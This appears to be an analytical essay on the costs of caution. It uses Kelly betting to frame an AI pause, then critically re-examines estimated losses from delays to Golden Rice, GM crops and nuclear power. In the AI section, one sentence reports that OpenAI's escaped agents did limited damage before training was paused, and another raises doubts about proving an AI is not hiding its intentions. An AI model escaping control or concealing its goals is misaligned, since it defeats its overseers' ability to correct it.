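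Suppose a casino offers you a bet that you win 60 percent of the time. You double your stake if you win and lose it if you don't. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so this is a very good bet. Now suppose you start with $100 and stake everything each time. After ten bets you hold $619 on average, but that average comes entirely from a 0.6 percent chance of holding $102,400. Otherwise you have nothing left and can't keep playing.

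| Number of bets | Chance of having anything left if you stake everything | Average holding if you stake everything | Median holding if you stake a fifth each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | $249 | $111 |
| 10 | 0.6% | $619 | $122 |
| 20 | 0.004% | $3,834 | $150 |
| 100 | effectively zero | $8.3 billion | $749 |

The last column follows a rule that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. If you win with probability $p$ and stake a fraction $f$ of your money each time, then over many bets your money grows at a rate of

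$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

This is highest at $f = 2p - 1$, which is 0.2 when $p$ is 0.6. As $f$ approaches 1, the second term falls without limit, because at $f = 1$ a single loss ends the game.

Most technologies can do only limited damage. A terrible reactor accident may kill thousands of people and make a region uninhabitable, but everyone else survives and can build safer reactors or none. On this view, a society that turned down reactors was refusing good bets whose losses it could have recovered from. It could not recover from losing a bet on a technology that might kill everyone. If a civilisation made 100 such bets, each with a 1 percent chance of destroying it, it would have a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, chance of surviving them all, however much it gained from each success. So someone can consistently think that regulators were wrong about nuclear power and should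 still slow down AI.

The mathematics can't settle whether any gain could make up for a chance of losing everything, because that depends on your values. Kelly's rule is the best policy for someone who values each doubling of their money equally. But if every extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last, you should stake everything every time, because that gives the highest average. Most people would say no gain in wealth is worth a serious risk of human extinction, but some think a good enough future would be worth it.

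Ruin is also almost certain only if the gambler keeps playing. Some AI optimists expect superintelligence to protect us from most other dangers. If they are right, building it might be the last bet of this kind humanity has to make, and we would need to judge it as a single gamble.

Opponents of a pause can also use Kelly's rule to support their case. Companies work towards superintelligence in steps. They release a model, see what goes wrong and then build a slightly more capable one, which is similar to making many small bets. This is reassuring as long as the models that go wrong early on do limited damage and teach developers something. OpenAI's escaped agents did limited damage, for instance, and the company paused training. But unlike a gambler, who knows how much money is at stake, a developer may not know which model is the first that could do irreversible harm.

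### Doing nothing is also a risk

People who want to go ahead often reply that refusing to build AI also risks everything. AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, who wrote in 2022 that either we make advanced AI go well or "we wait for the asteroid to hit". In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but thought that without AI there was a more than 50 percent chance that we would "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. His main worry was engineered pandemics, and the others were economic stagnation, falling birth rates and worsening government.

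The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people can recover from a badly governed century but not from extinction. Alexander didn't treat the comparison as a reason to hurry, and thought that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without making social collapse much more likely. Heninger finds the 50 percent far too high. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 30 from pandemics and other biological threats and 1 in a million from asteroids. Heninger adds that if AI is more dangerous than synthetic biology, rushing AI to protect ourselves from synthetic biology makes no sense.

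Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, discussed this trade-off in a personal essay in March 2026, using a figure of about 0.1 percent a year for the existential risk from everything other than AI. Alexander's 50 percent in a century is about 0.7 percent a year, if we treat all of it as equally bad. Ten years of waiting would therefore add about 1 percentage point of risk on Carlsmith's figure and nearly 7 on Alexander's.

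The argument from ruin therefore holds only if there is a real chance that AI causes an irreversible catastrophe and a delay would reduce that chance by more than the danger of waiting. If researchers learned nothing useful during a pause, everyone would live a few more years and then face the same gamble. The argument also fails if the risk from AI is as small as the risk from asteroids. Neither the history of nuclear power nor the mathematics of betting can establish how large the risk from AI is.

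### How strict the rules should be

Carlsmith allows that the rules for aviation, medicines, banking and nuclear power may be over-zealous. But Carlsmith thinks a company whose mistake could kill every living human should have to make a safety case "at least as detailed" as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Carlsmith would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the system met clear standards, and calls this "vastly more" than AI companies have to do now.

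Many opponents of a pause would reply that these are the rules that killed the nuclear industry. Barnett's doubt about whether a company could prove its AI isn't hiding its intentions applies here too. If none could, requiring that proof would amount to a ban.

Carlsmith is aware of this danger, and criticises advocates who would continue a halt until there was a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. Carlsmith also thinks some advocates are too willing to demand restraint when the risk is 1 percent or less, without asking how quickly safety research is reducing it. Instead of one long pause, Carlsmith would prefer standards applied at each new level of capability, which officials could adjust if, for instance, less careful projects were catching up.

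In November 2026, Katja Grace argued that people worry far too much about getting the regulations exactly right. Grace called the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" beside those of under-regulating it, and said clumsy rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, which Grace doesn't consider a serious problem. The argument makes sense if the danger is anywhere near as large as Grace fears. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 80 million deaths among people alive today, so a rule that removed it would justify a lot of inconvenience.

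But a strict rule doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, and one that mostly burdened careful companies could make things worse. If Amodei is right about what AI could do for medicine, a mistaken delay of several decades would be a disaster, though a lesser one than extinction. Grace's comparison works best for rules that plausibly address the worst dangers and can be changed later.

### Reactor regulation as a model

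Some scholars see nuclear regulation mainly as something to learn from. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Most of the review covers the early years of the atomic bomb, rivalry between states, and international treaties and agencies, but one group of works deals with domestic safety rules.

Works on domestic safety treat the rules for reactors and other risky industries, such as aviation, as precedents to adapt. One proposal would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed limit, a principle that Hatz calls a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation. Others would create a single regulator with deep technical expertise, or a system for reporting accidents and near misses. Hatz finds this literature "quite optimistic" about building on what other industries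 already do. It deals with how to make a dangerous technology safer. An AI regulator would also have to work out what that safety requires giving up, which is the question raised by people who blame regulation for the lack of reactors.

Critics of the analogy point out that AI is mostly software, which is much harder to track than uranium, and that private companies have led its development. Governments also disagree about the risks of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, such as deterrence, and warn against repeating old mistakes. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, in one scholar's reading because it looked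 like a way to preserve the American lead. A plan to freeze AI development while one country was ahead might look much the same to the others.

Hatz also counts it as a useful lesson to find that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That is reasonable if the aim is to collect ideas, but it means the analogy can be useful without helping to predict how an AI pause would turn out. Several scholars in the review are also cautious about prediction because there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can observe how it would have gone under different policies.

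## How much was lost by delaying genetically modified crops

Golden Rice is the crop people mention most often when they argue that caution kills, and it is a good test of that argument. Its developers offered it free to poor farmers, and nobody has shown that it harms anyone. But published estimates of deaths from vitamin A deficiency differ enormously. *An overview of agriculture, nutrition and fortification, supplementation and biofortification* (Dubock, 2017) attributed about 4,500 preventable child deaths a day, or 1.6 million a year, to the deficiency. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths by cause, puts the worldwide total for 2021 at about 17,000. Deficiency has become less common, but the decline over those few years was far too small to explain the difference, so most of it must come from how researchers count deaths.

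### What India's delay implies about its fears

The best-known calculation is in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014). Earlier studies suggested that Golden Rice would save many Indian lives very cheaply, yet India hadn't approved it. The two agricultural economists assumed that the government feared some further cost, and calculated how large that cost would have to be to justify waiting. They used a real option model, which values the chance to wait and learn before taking an irreversible step.

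In the model, the government knows the health benefits of the rice and what it would spend on introducing it. It doesn't know whether the rice would also do irreversible harm, environmental or simply political, which Wesseler and Zilberman call the perceived cost. New information will eventually show whether the harm is real, but nobody knows when. The government can introduce the rice now and accept the risk, or it can wait, while children keep dying, and go ahead only if the fear proves unfounded.

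Let $N$ be the benefits minus the known costs, $G$ the perceived cost, and $q$ the chance that the fear is unfounded. Let $h$ be the chance per year that the answer arrives, and $\mu$ the discount rate. The government should introduce the rice at once if

$$N - G > q\,\frac{h}{\mu + h}\,N$$

The left side is the value of acting now. The right side is the value of waiting, which is smaller than $N$ because the government may never go ahead, and if it does, the benefits come later.

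Wesseler and Zilberman set $q$ at 0.5 and $h$ at 0.1, so the answer takes ten years to arrive on average. They discounted at 3 percent a year, which makes $h/(\mu+h)$ equal to 0.772. For the benefits, they used the pessimistic scenario from an earlier Indian study and valued each DALY at a deliberately low $500. The benefits over all future years came to $2.78 billion. Subtracting about $16 million for a publicity campaign and $4 million for keeping the seed up to date left $2.76 billion. The value of waiting was therefore 0.5 × 0.772 × $2.76 billion, or about $1.07 billion.

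Waiting made sense only if the government feared a cost of at least the difference, $1.70 billion. Spread over ten years with interest, this is about $199 million a year. In the optimistic scenario, where the rice does much more good, the figure is $1.36 billion a year.

The $199 million is the cost the government must have feared if it was weighing costs and benefits in this way, not a cost that anyone observed or a measure of damage done by campaigners. The formula also subtracts the perceived cost in full, even though there is an even chance that it is zero. The $1.70 billion therefore makes sense only as an average, for example of an even chance of losing $3.4 billion and an even chance of losing nothing. A confirmed loss of $1.70 billion would be smaller than the benefits, so the government should still introduce the rice.

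The model helps explain why opposition works. The sooner a government expects an answer, the more it gains by waiting and the less fear it needs to justify the wait. Cutting the average time to an answer from ten years to one would lower the threshold from $1.70 billion to $1.42 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that opponents benefit from raising new doubts just before a decision, whether or not the doubts are true. By the same reasoning, a pause on AI is easier to justify if researchers expect to learn something important soon.

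### The 1.4 million life years

In the same article, Wesseler and Zilberman also estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life years to the delay, a figure that doesn't depend on the option model. They added up the healthy life years that the rice would save if India introduced it at the start of 2002, discounting later years, and got 5.567 million. For an introduction ten years later, the total was 4.142 million, a difference of 1.425 million. Without discounting, the difference is 2.04 million, or 204,000 a year for ten years.

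These life years are disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), so they include blindness and illness as well as early death. A ten-year delay pushes back the whole spread of the seed, as in the vaccine example, so India hadn't lost all of these years by 2012, although the article describes them as lost "over the past decade".

The assumed benefit is modest by the standards of the debate. The earlier Indian study estimated the country's burden from vitamin A deficiency at 2.3 million DALYs a year, including about 71,600 child deaths. Saving 204,000 DALYs a year would remove about 9 percent of that burden. If deaths fell in proportion, the rice would save about 6,000 Indian children a year. The 1.4 million figure spread well beyond economics. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used it to argue that the opponents were to blame for real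 deaths.

Critics objected that nobody had a finished Golden Rice to sell in 2002, and that there were other ways to supply vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that experienced rice breeders had expected the crop to be ready by 2002, and that regulation had delayed it. They accepted that affordable alternatives would make the rice unnecessary, and that vitamin A deficiency had already fallen in the Philippines. But it persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where they expected the alternatives to be expensive. They still concluded that misguided regulation had caused the loss of "millions" of healthy life years.

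### Olvera's 106,000 deaths

In the newer *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026), Abi Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, estimates that the campaign against Golden Rice led to the deaths of about 106,000 children in eleven countries between 2006 and 2024. Olvera also estimates that it left 210,000 to 425,000 children blind, and puts the total loss at 7 to 12 million healthy life years. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) brought the death estimate to a wide audience and called the calculations conservative.

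India accounts for 79,000 of the deaths. The method is easiest to follow in a single-year example, which assumes that all the rice India grew in 2024 was Golden Rice.

| Step in Olvera's calculation for India, 2024 | Children |
|---|---|
| Deaths under the age of five | 560,000 |
| Deaths due to vitamin A deficiency (21%) | 117,000 |
| Of these, children whom supplements don't protect (58%) | 68,000 |
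| Of these, children in rice-eating states (55%) | 37,000 |
| Deaths that the rice would prevent (37%) | 14,000 |
| Same, allowing for weaker results in some trials (75%) | 10,400 |

The 37 percent in the fifth row is based on how much vitamin the rice would deliver. Olvera estimates that an Indian child would get 19 percent of the daily requirement from it, and assumes that the first part of a dose does the most good. For the cumulative total, Olvera assumes that farmers adopt the rice gradually, starting in 2006 in the Philippines and 2009 in India, up to a maximum of 70 percent.

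Olvera gives a range of 71,000 to 141,000 deaths, but this accounts only for uncertainty about how much vitamin A reduces child mortality. Pooled trials of supplements suggest a reduction of 12 or 24 percent, depending on the statistical method. The largest trial, in northern India, found only about 4 percent.

One objection to the estimate is that it relies on death rates from decades ago and may be 3 to 10 times too high. Olvera calculates deaths rather than taking them from old counts, but the formula has a similar effect because it combines old surveys of deficiency with old estimates of how dangerous deficiency is. For 2021, it gives about 145,000 Indian deaths from vitamin A deficiency before the final adjustment, while the Global Burden of Disease study puts the worldwide total at 17,000. Olvera estimates that Golden Rice would have saved 10,300 children that year. That is 60 percent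 of the study's worldwide total, even though the rice meets only about a fifth of a child's vitamin A needs and many of the children would never eat it.

The 17,000 could be too low, since it counts only deaths through a few infections such as measles and diarrhoea. But at least two of Olvera's inputs look too high whatever the true total. The first is the share of Indian children who are deficient. Olvera starts from 57 percent in 2000 and reduces it by 2 percent a year, which gives about 40 percent in 2017. A national survey in 2016–18, which Olvera cites in a note, found 17.5 percent. If the share fell steadily from 57 percent to that level and kept falling at the same rate, Olvera's formula gives 36,000 Indian deaths instead of 79,000, and about 64,000 across all eleven countries. (The surveys used different methods, so the 57 percent may have been too high as well.)

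The second is the number of deaths that vitamin A could prevent. Olvera applies the formula to all deaths under the age of five, but more than half of those deaths in India occur in the first month of life, when children are too young to eat rice. Excluding these deaths as well would reduce the Indian figure to roughly 15,000.

The total also depends on how much beta-carotene survives storage. Olvera assumes that 65 percent remains after three to six months in a tropical climate, but the laboratory study cited for this found about 13 percent left after ten weeks. Replacing 65 percent with 13 percent, and changing nothing else, lowers the total for all countries from 106,000 to about 40,000.

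The estimate of healthy life years lost is even weaker, because most of those years come from blindness. Olvera multiplies the number of deaths by two to four to get the number of blinded children, and counts about 35 years of blindness for each. But Wesseler and Zilberman note that more than half of the children who go blind from vitamin A deficiency die within a year. Olvera therefore counts 35 years of blindness for many children who didn't live that long, some of whom are probably already counted among the deaths.

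Olvera published the full script and asked for corrections. In June 2026 the estimate was still about 106,000.

### Was regulation the cause?

The estimates also depend on when a usable rice would have reached children without the opposition.

Even without delays, a useful Golden Rice almost certainly wouldn't have been ready by 2002. The first version contained 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Under Olvera's assumptions about diet, storage and cooking, it would have supplied about 5 percent of an Indian child's daily vitamin A requirement. The richer version came in 2005, and breeders then had to cross the new genes into the varieties that Asian farmers grow, which takes several generations of plants.

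The crossing went badly. Engineers insert genes at a more or less random place in the plant's genome, and each successful insertion is called an event. The developers first concentrated on an event called GR2-R. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which led the work in the Philippines, reported that rice with this event yielded less than local varieties. Indian researchers later found that the insertion had damaged a gene involved in growth, which made their plants stunted and pale. The developers switched to another event, GR2E, and first asked a regulator to approve it in late 2016.

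The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development scholar Dominic Glover studied the work in the Philippines and concluded that activists weren't the main problem, according to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. Stone made the same case in the World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016), arguing that the rice had not done well in test plots and that nobody had yet submitted it to the Philippine regulator. The campaign group GMWatch's *GM Golden Rice “could save a million kids a year”* also attributes the delay to technical issues, including the years it took to get enough beta-carotene into the grain. Genetic Literacy Project's *Activists played ‘no role’ in delaying Golden Rice’?* (2016) disputes Stone's account and points to the large resources opponents spent on stopping the crop.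 Opponents also destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013, though it was one of several sites.

Wesseler and Zilberman make the best reply to Stone and Glover in their answer to critics. Regulators assess each event separately, and each assessment is expensive, so a developer has to choose one event early. If that event fails, years of crossing are wasted. Under looser rules, developers could have tried many events at once in many local varieties and kept the best. This convincingly explains how regulation can slow a crop before any regulator has seen it. But plant breeders would have needed some years for the work under any rules, and nobody has estimated how many of the years between 2005 and 2016 looser rules would have saved.

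The Philippine regulators' delay is easier to date. They took from 2017 to December 2019 to approve the rice as food and until July 2021 to approve it for growing.

The estimated death toll depends heavily on the assumed start date. If GR2E was the first usable version, and India had welcomed it and started in 2019 instead of 2009, Olvera's formula would give about 4,400 Indian deaths by the end of 2024 instead of 79,000. That is a 94 percent reduction with every other assumption unchanged, though the loss would keep growing after 2024.

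Farmers and parents would also have had to want the rice. Olvera's ceiling of 70 percent is based partly on IR8, a variety that spread through the Philippines in the 1960s and 1970s. But IR8 gave farmers much bigger harvests, while Golden Rice gives them nothing extra. The benefit goes to the children who eat it, and their parents have to accept yellow rice. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey by researchers at Mapúa University in the Philippines, which found that people were more willing to accept the rice if it had been communicated well to them and they expected to find it in shops. That is encouraging, but people often tell researchers they would buy something and then don't.

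Supplements were also a real alternative. Health workers give young children a large dose of vitamin A twice a year, and according to Olvera this reaches about 75 percent of the targeted children worldwide, though only about 60 percent in India. In the Philippines, national surveys found that deficiency among young children fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to about 15 percent in 2008, when Golden Rice was not yet on sale. The economic argument for the rice is that seed has to be paid for only once. In Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, Bjørn Lomborg put the cost of saving a life in India at $4,300 with supplements, $2,700 with fortified food and $100 with Golden Rice. The $100 figure was a forecast, since nobody had grown the crop commercially. The same article announced that the Philippines would grow the rice, but it took most of another decade for that to happen.

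Opposition to Golden Rice probably led to children's deaths, but an estimate of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands by 2024 is much easier to defend than 106,000.

### Where Golden Rice stands now

Filipino farmers harvested almost 70 tonnes in 2022, in a country that grows around 20 million tonnes of rice a year. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the growing permit, and PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local varieties, had to stop commercial planting (PhilRice, 2024). The court modified its ruling that August, and PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. The appeal was still open in December 2025, according to a US government report cited by the Manila Bulletin (2025), and Olvera listed it as pending in June 2026. The Supreme Court's ruling is hard to predict. In 2015 it stopped field trials, growing and imports of modified crops, then reversed that decision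 the next year (Inquirer).

By June 2026, more than eight years after the developers applied, Bangladesh had still not decided, and no country was growing the rice commercially.

Philippine regulators remain open to engineered rice. In April 2026 they approved another one, with extra iron and zinc, for commercial growing, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). It still has to go through variety registration and tests of its effect on nutrition. Opponents are already asking the government to suspend it. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), the farmers' network MASIPAG argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that companies would end up owning the seed. The first point is true, but it isn't a reason to withhold iron-enriched rice from children who are anaemic now.

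### Crops that farmers did plant

Economists can judge most other engineered crops by their results on farms, because farmers in some countries have grown such crops since 1996. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that, on average, the crops raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and reduced chemical pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger for insect-resistant crops than for those that tolerate a weedkiller, and larger in poor countries than in rich ones. In a report on a workshop it ran with an industry group, ISAAA says a survey of four Philippine provinces found that insect-resistant maize raised productivity by 30 percent on average, although the seed cost about twice as much.

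Studies like these often compare farmers who bought the seed with farmers who didn't, and the buyers may have been better farmers anyway. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies looked instead at national yields of maize, cotton and soybeans, and found no sign that they had risen faster after American farmers switched to engineered seed. Not all the crops reduce chemical use, either. American growers of weedkiller-tolerant soybeans used more weedkiller than other soybean growers.

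Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, avoided part of this problem. They compared national yields before and after engineered seed became available, for crops that had an engineered version and crops that didn't, in countries that allowed the seed and countries that didn't. This comparison isn't distorted by better farmers choosing the engineered seed. Yields rose, most of all in poor countries. They estimated that without engineered crops, the world would have needed 3.4 percent more cropland to produce what it did in 2019, and that bans had held the worldwide gain to a third of what it could have been. This is probably the best evidence that restricting these crops caused a real loss, though the estimate for bans assumes that the crops would do as well in the countries that banned them as in similar countries that didn't.

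The loss of life is much less certain. Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone Benefits of Important Food Crop Improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, applied a version of the real option model to three crops. One was a cowpea that resists the pod borer, a caterpillar that can ruin much of the harvest. They estimated that Nigeria would lose $33 million to $46 million and between 100 and 3,000 lives if the cowpea were delayed by one year. The highest estimate for lives is 30 times the lowest, compared with about 1.4 times for money, because it is much harder to tell how many people a bigger harvest keeps alive than what the harvest is worth. Nigeria approved the cowpea in 2019. For insect-resistant maize in Kenya and disease-resistant cooking bananas in Uganda, the estimated losses over about a decade ranged from roughly 500 to a few thousand lives in each country.

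Europe's slow adoption of engineered crops may have raised greenhouse gas emissions, though it caused hardly any hunger there. *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation* (Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim, 2022) estimates that if European farmers had adopted five engineered crops as widely as American farmers, emissions would have been lower by 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, equivalent to 7.5 percent of European farm emissions. Most of this saving depends on higher European yields leading farmers in other countries to clear less land, which nobody can observe. The yield figures also come mainly from places with different pests and farming methods, so European farmers might have gained less.

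### What the delays taught, and Europe's new rules

Safety testing of engineered crops has sometimes prevented harm. In the mid-1990s a seed company developed a soybean with a gene from the Brazil nut, but dropped it before it reached the market because tests showed that people with nut allergies would react to it. A targeted laboratory test was enough to find the problem, and no country had to stop approving other crops.

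Longer delays gave Europe time to watch what happened to people who ate the crops elsewhere. By 2010 the European Commission had funded more than 130 research projects over 25 years, and it concluded from them that engineered crops were no riskier in themselves than conventional ones. The National Academies committee reached a similar view of the health evidence in 2016. Farmers did discover some problems, mainly weeds and insects that became resistant, but they did so by growing the crops.

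The evidence had largely shown that the main health fear was unfounded. Under the real option model, a government that had waited for that evidence should then have allowed the crops. Further waiting has taught people little about whether the food is safe, so Europe's remaining restrictions need some other justification, such as voters not wanting the crops.

Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States and the Philippines found no reason to think Golden Rice unsafe to eat. Analysts also found that the Philippine lines contained only 3.57 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, about a tenth of the level in the richest laboratory rice. That finding was useful, but it concerned how well the rice would work, and analysts would have learned it just as quickly if farmers had been growing the rice.

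In 2018, the European Union's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the strict rules for genetically modified organisms. On June 17, 2026, Parliament adopted a law that loosens the rules for some newer techniques, mainly gene editing, which makes small changes to a plant's own DNA and doesn't need to add genes from another species. The law took effect on July 16 and will apply in full from July 17, 2028, according to ISAAA's *Plant Innovation Updates* (2026), so edited plants will have spent ten years under the old rules.

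The law creates two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials confirm they qualify. They will need no risk assessment, and only their seed will need a label. Plants with more complex changes stay under the existing rules, as the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide can't enter the first category, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

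That exclusion covers the two traits behind most of the measured gains from engineered crops. Golden Rice wouldn't qualify either, because it contains genes from other species. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists further limits, including restrictions in organic farming, unresolved worries about patents, and the lack of a comparable route for edited farm animals. The reform may prevent some future losses but recovers almost none of the losses in the table.

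| Estimate | Counterfactual | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesseler and Zilberman, perceived cost | India could have introduced Golden Rice in 2002 | At least $199 million a year | Infers a fear from a delay that had other causes |
| Wesseler and Zilberman, life years | Same | 1.4 million DALYs | No finished rice in 2002 |
| Olvera | Eleven countries start between 2006 and 2013 | 106,000 child deaths; 7 to 12 million healthy life years | Early start, high deficiency rates, includes newborns |
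| Wesseler, Smart and colleagues | Nigeria approves its cowpea a year earlier | $33–46 million and 100–3,000 lives | Uncertain step from harvests to lives |
| Hansen and Wingender | No country bans growing engineered crops | Worldwide gain up to three times as large | Assumes similar results in countries with bans |
| Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim | Europe adopts five crops at American rates | 33 million tonnes of emissions avoided a year | Relies on foreign yields and unobserved land clearing |

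## How much was lost by building fewer nuclear plants

When a utility doesn't build a reactor, another power station supplies the electricity, and for most of the past fifty years that station usually burned coal or gas. Coal smoke contains fine particles that damage the heart and lungs, so people downwind die earlier. Nearly every estimate of the loss therefore counts the missing reactors, then the coal and gas burned instead, and then the deaths from the extra pollution.

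A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough electricity for about 300,000 German homes for a year. *Perspectives on nuclear power* (Weibezahn, Steigerwald and colleagues) reports that the world's 417 reactors produced 2,778 TWh in 2024, or about 6.7 TWh each. If coal power kills 30 people per TWh, each reactor not built leads to about 200 deaths a year when coal supplies the electricity instead.

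The calculation is simplest for reactors that utilities did build. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen assumed that coal and gas would otherwise have supplied the same electricity. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang 2017) reports their estimate that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1971 and 2009. A coal plant emits about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide per TWh, so this works out at roughly 29 deaths per TWh. Their estimates ranged from 420,000 to 7 million deaths prevented, because researchers disagree about how deadly coal smoke is.

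### 318 million life years after Chernobyl

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), Makarin, Qian and Wang estimated that the decline in nuclear building after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million life years worldwide. They call the paper preliminary, but the estimate spread quickly after Tabarrok wrote about it in *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) on Marginal Revolution.

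They began with the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, and compared the yearly growth in operating reactors before and after the accident. Afterwards, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year. Over 38 years, that makes

$$0.301 \times 34 \times 38 \approx 389 \text{ missing reactors}$$

The pollution estimate uses satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020. When a new nuclear plant opened outside China, haze over the nearest city fell by almost a fifth; in China the fall was larger. A NASA formula converts the haze into fine particles, and an index from the University of Chicago converts the particles into life expectancy. Multiplying by the number of people exposed gives 816,058 life years for each plant, or about 318 million for 389 plants.

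They acknowledged some of the weaknesses. They wrote that the figure "should not be interpreted literally", partly because the pollution data begin long after the accident. They also couldn't quantify the main benefit of having fewer reactors, which is a lower chance of another meltdown.

The total also treats each of the 389 missing reactors as a whole plant. The 816,058 life years is the benefit of one plant, and most plants have two or more reactors, so correcting this alone would roughly halve the total. The Chicago index assumes that people breathe the cleaner air all their lives, but many of the missing reactors would have opened only in the past twenty years. No new plant opened in the United States or Britain during the years the satellite data cover, so the estimates for those countries depend on changes in air quality elsewhere.

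The estimated drop of 0.301 is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.55, which means from 70 to 710 missing reactors. When Makarin and colleagues adjusted for each country's income, the estimate more than doubled to 0.683, which would mean about 880 missing reactors.

The most serious problem is timing. The comparison is between the years before and after 1986, with no group of countries unaffected by Chernobyl, so anything else that changed around then counts as an effect of the accident. Reactors take so long to build that those opening in the late 1980s mostly reflected decisions from the 1970s. In Lang's data, construction starts peaked in 1976 and openings in 1985, the year before Chernobyl.

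American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1978, and they cancelled nearly all the ones they had ordered after 1973. The number of American reactors would therefore have levelled off around 1990 even without the Chernobyl accident. Yet Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 missing American reactors to the accident, and a resulting loss of 141 million life years, or 44 percent of the worldwide total.

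Chernobyl did stop some reactors. Italy gave up nuclear power the next year, and protesters elsewhere had a better chance of delaying half-built plants. An earlier summary of the work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the decline to longer construction delays in democracies. But such delays would account for far fewer than 389 reactors.

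### If the 1960s had continued

Peter Lang, a researcher at the Australian National University, dates the break much earlier. He reanalysed reactor construction costs, excluding interest, from a study by Jessica Lovering and colleagues. The data covered seven countries that had together built 58 percent of the world's power reactors.

Lang summarises each country's record with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls each time total capacity doubles. If the cost is proportional to $C^b$, where $C$ is the world's cumulative capacity, the learning rate is

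$$L = 1 - 2^b$$

In the United States, each doubling of cumulative capacity cut the cost of reactors by 23 percent until the late 1960s. After that, each doubling raised the cost by 94 percent. Within a few years, costs were also rising in the other countries studied, except South Korea. It started building in 1972, and its costs fell by 33 percent with each doubling.

Lang then extended the early trends to 2015 in two ways. In the cautious version, the world keeps opening 30 gigawatts of reactors a year, as it did in the mid-1980s, and has 1,096 gigawatts by 2015 instead of the actual 383. The extra reactors replace 69,000 TWh of coal power. Lang assumes coal causes 60 deaths per TWh, so this prevents 4.2 million deaths. In the other version, construction keeps accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976. Reactors replace all the world's coal power by about 2000 and then start to replace gas,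 which prevents 9.5 million deaths in total.

Sixty deaths per TWh is about twice the rate implied by Kharecha and Hansen's totals. Using their rate lowers the cautious estimate to 2 million deaths.

It is also hard to believe that costs would have kept falling for another 45 years. Lang projects that by 2015 an American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt of capacity with only as much construction as actually took place, and $177 with accelerating construction. The actual cost was about $3,900. A coal plant, which needs similar turbines and cooling equipment, costs well over $1,000 per kilowatt in most rich countries. Lang replies that nothing in physics ruled out further reductions, and that other complex industries achieved them. That may be so, but in most industries the early savings are also easier to achieve than the later ones.

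Lang points out that forecasters in the 1970s expected between 913 and 1,722 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, and that the accelerating version falls within this range. But the forecasters generally expected electricity demand to keep growing at its 1960s pace, and it didn't.

### Why the two estimates can't be added

Adding the 318 million life years to the several million deaths would count many of the same victims twice, because both estimates include some of the same unbuilt reactors. For example, Lang would attribute the loss of a reactor that might have opened in Ohio in 1995 to costs that began rising in the late 1960s, while Makarin and colleagues would attribute it to Chernobyl.

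To compare the two, we need to know how many years of life the average person killed by air pollution loses. In rich countries it is around ten, because most victims are old. The worldwide average is perhaps 25, because air pollution also kills infants in poor countries.

| Years of life lost per death | Makarin and colleagues, in deaths | Lang, in life years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 million | 42–95 million |
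| 25 | 13 million | 105–238 million |
| 80 | 4 million | 336–760 million |

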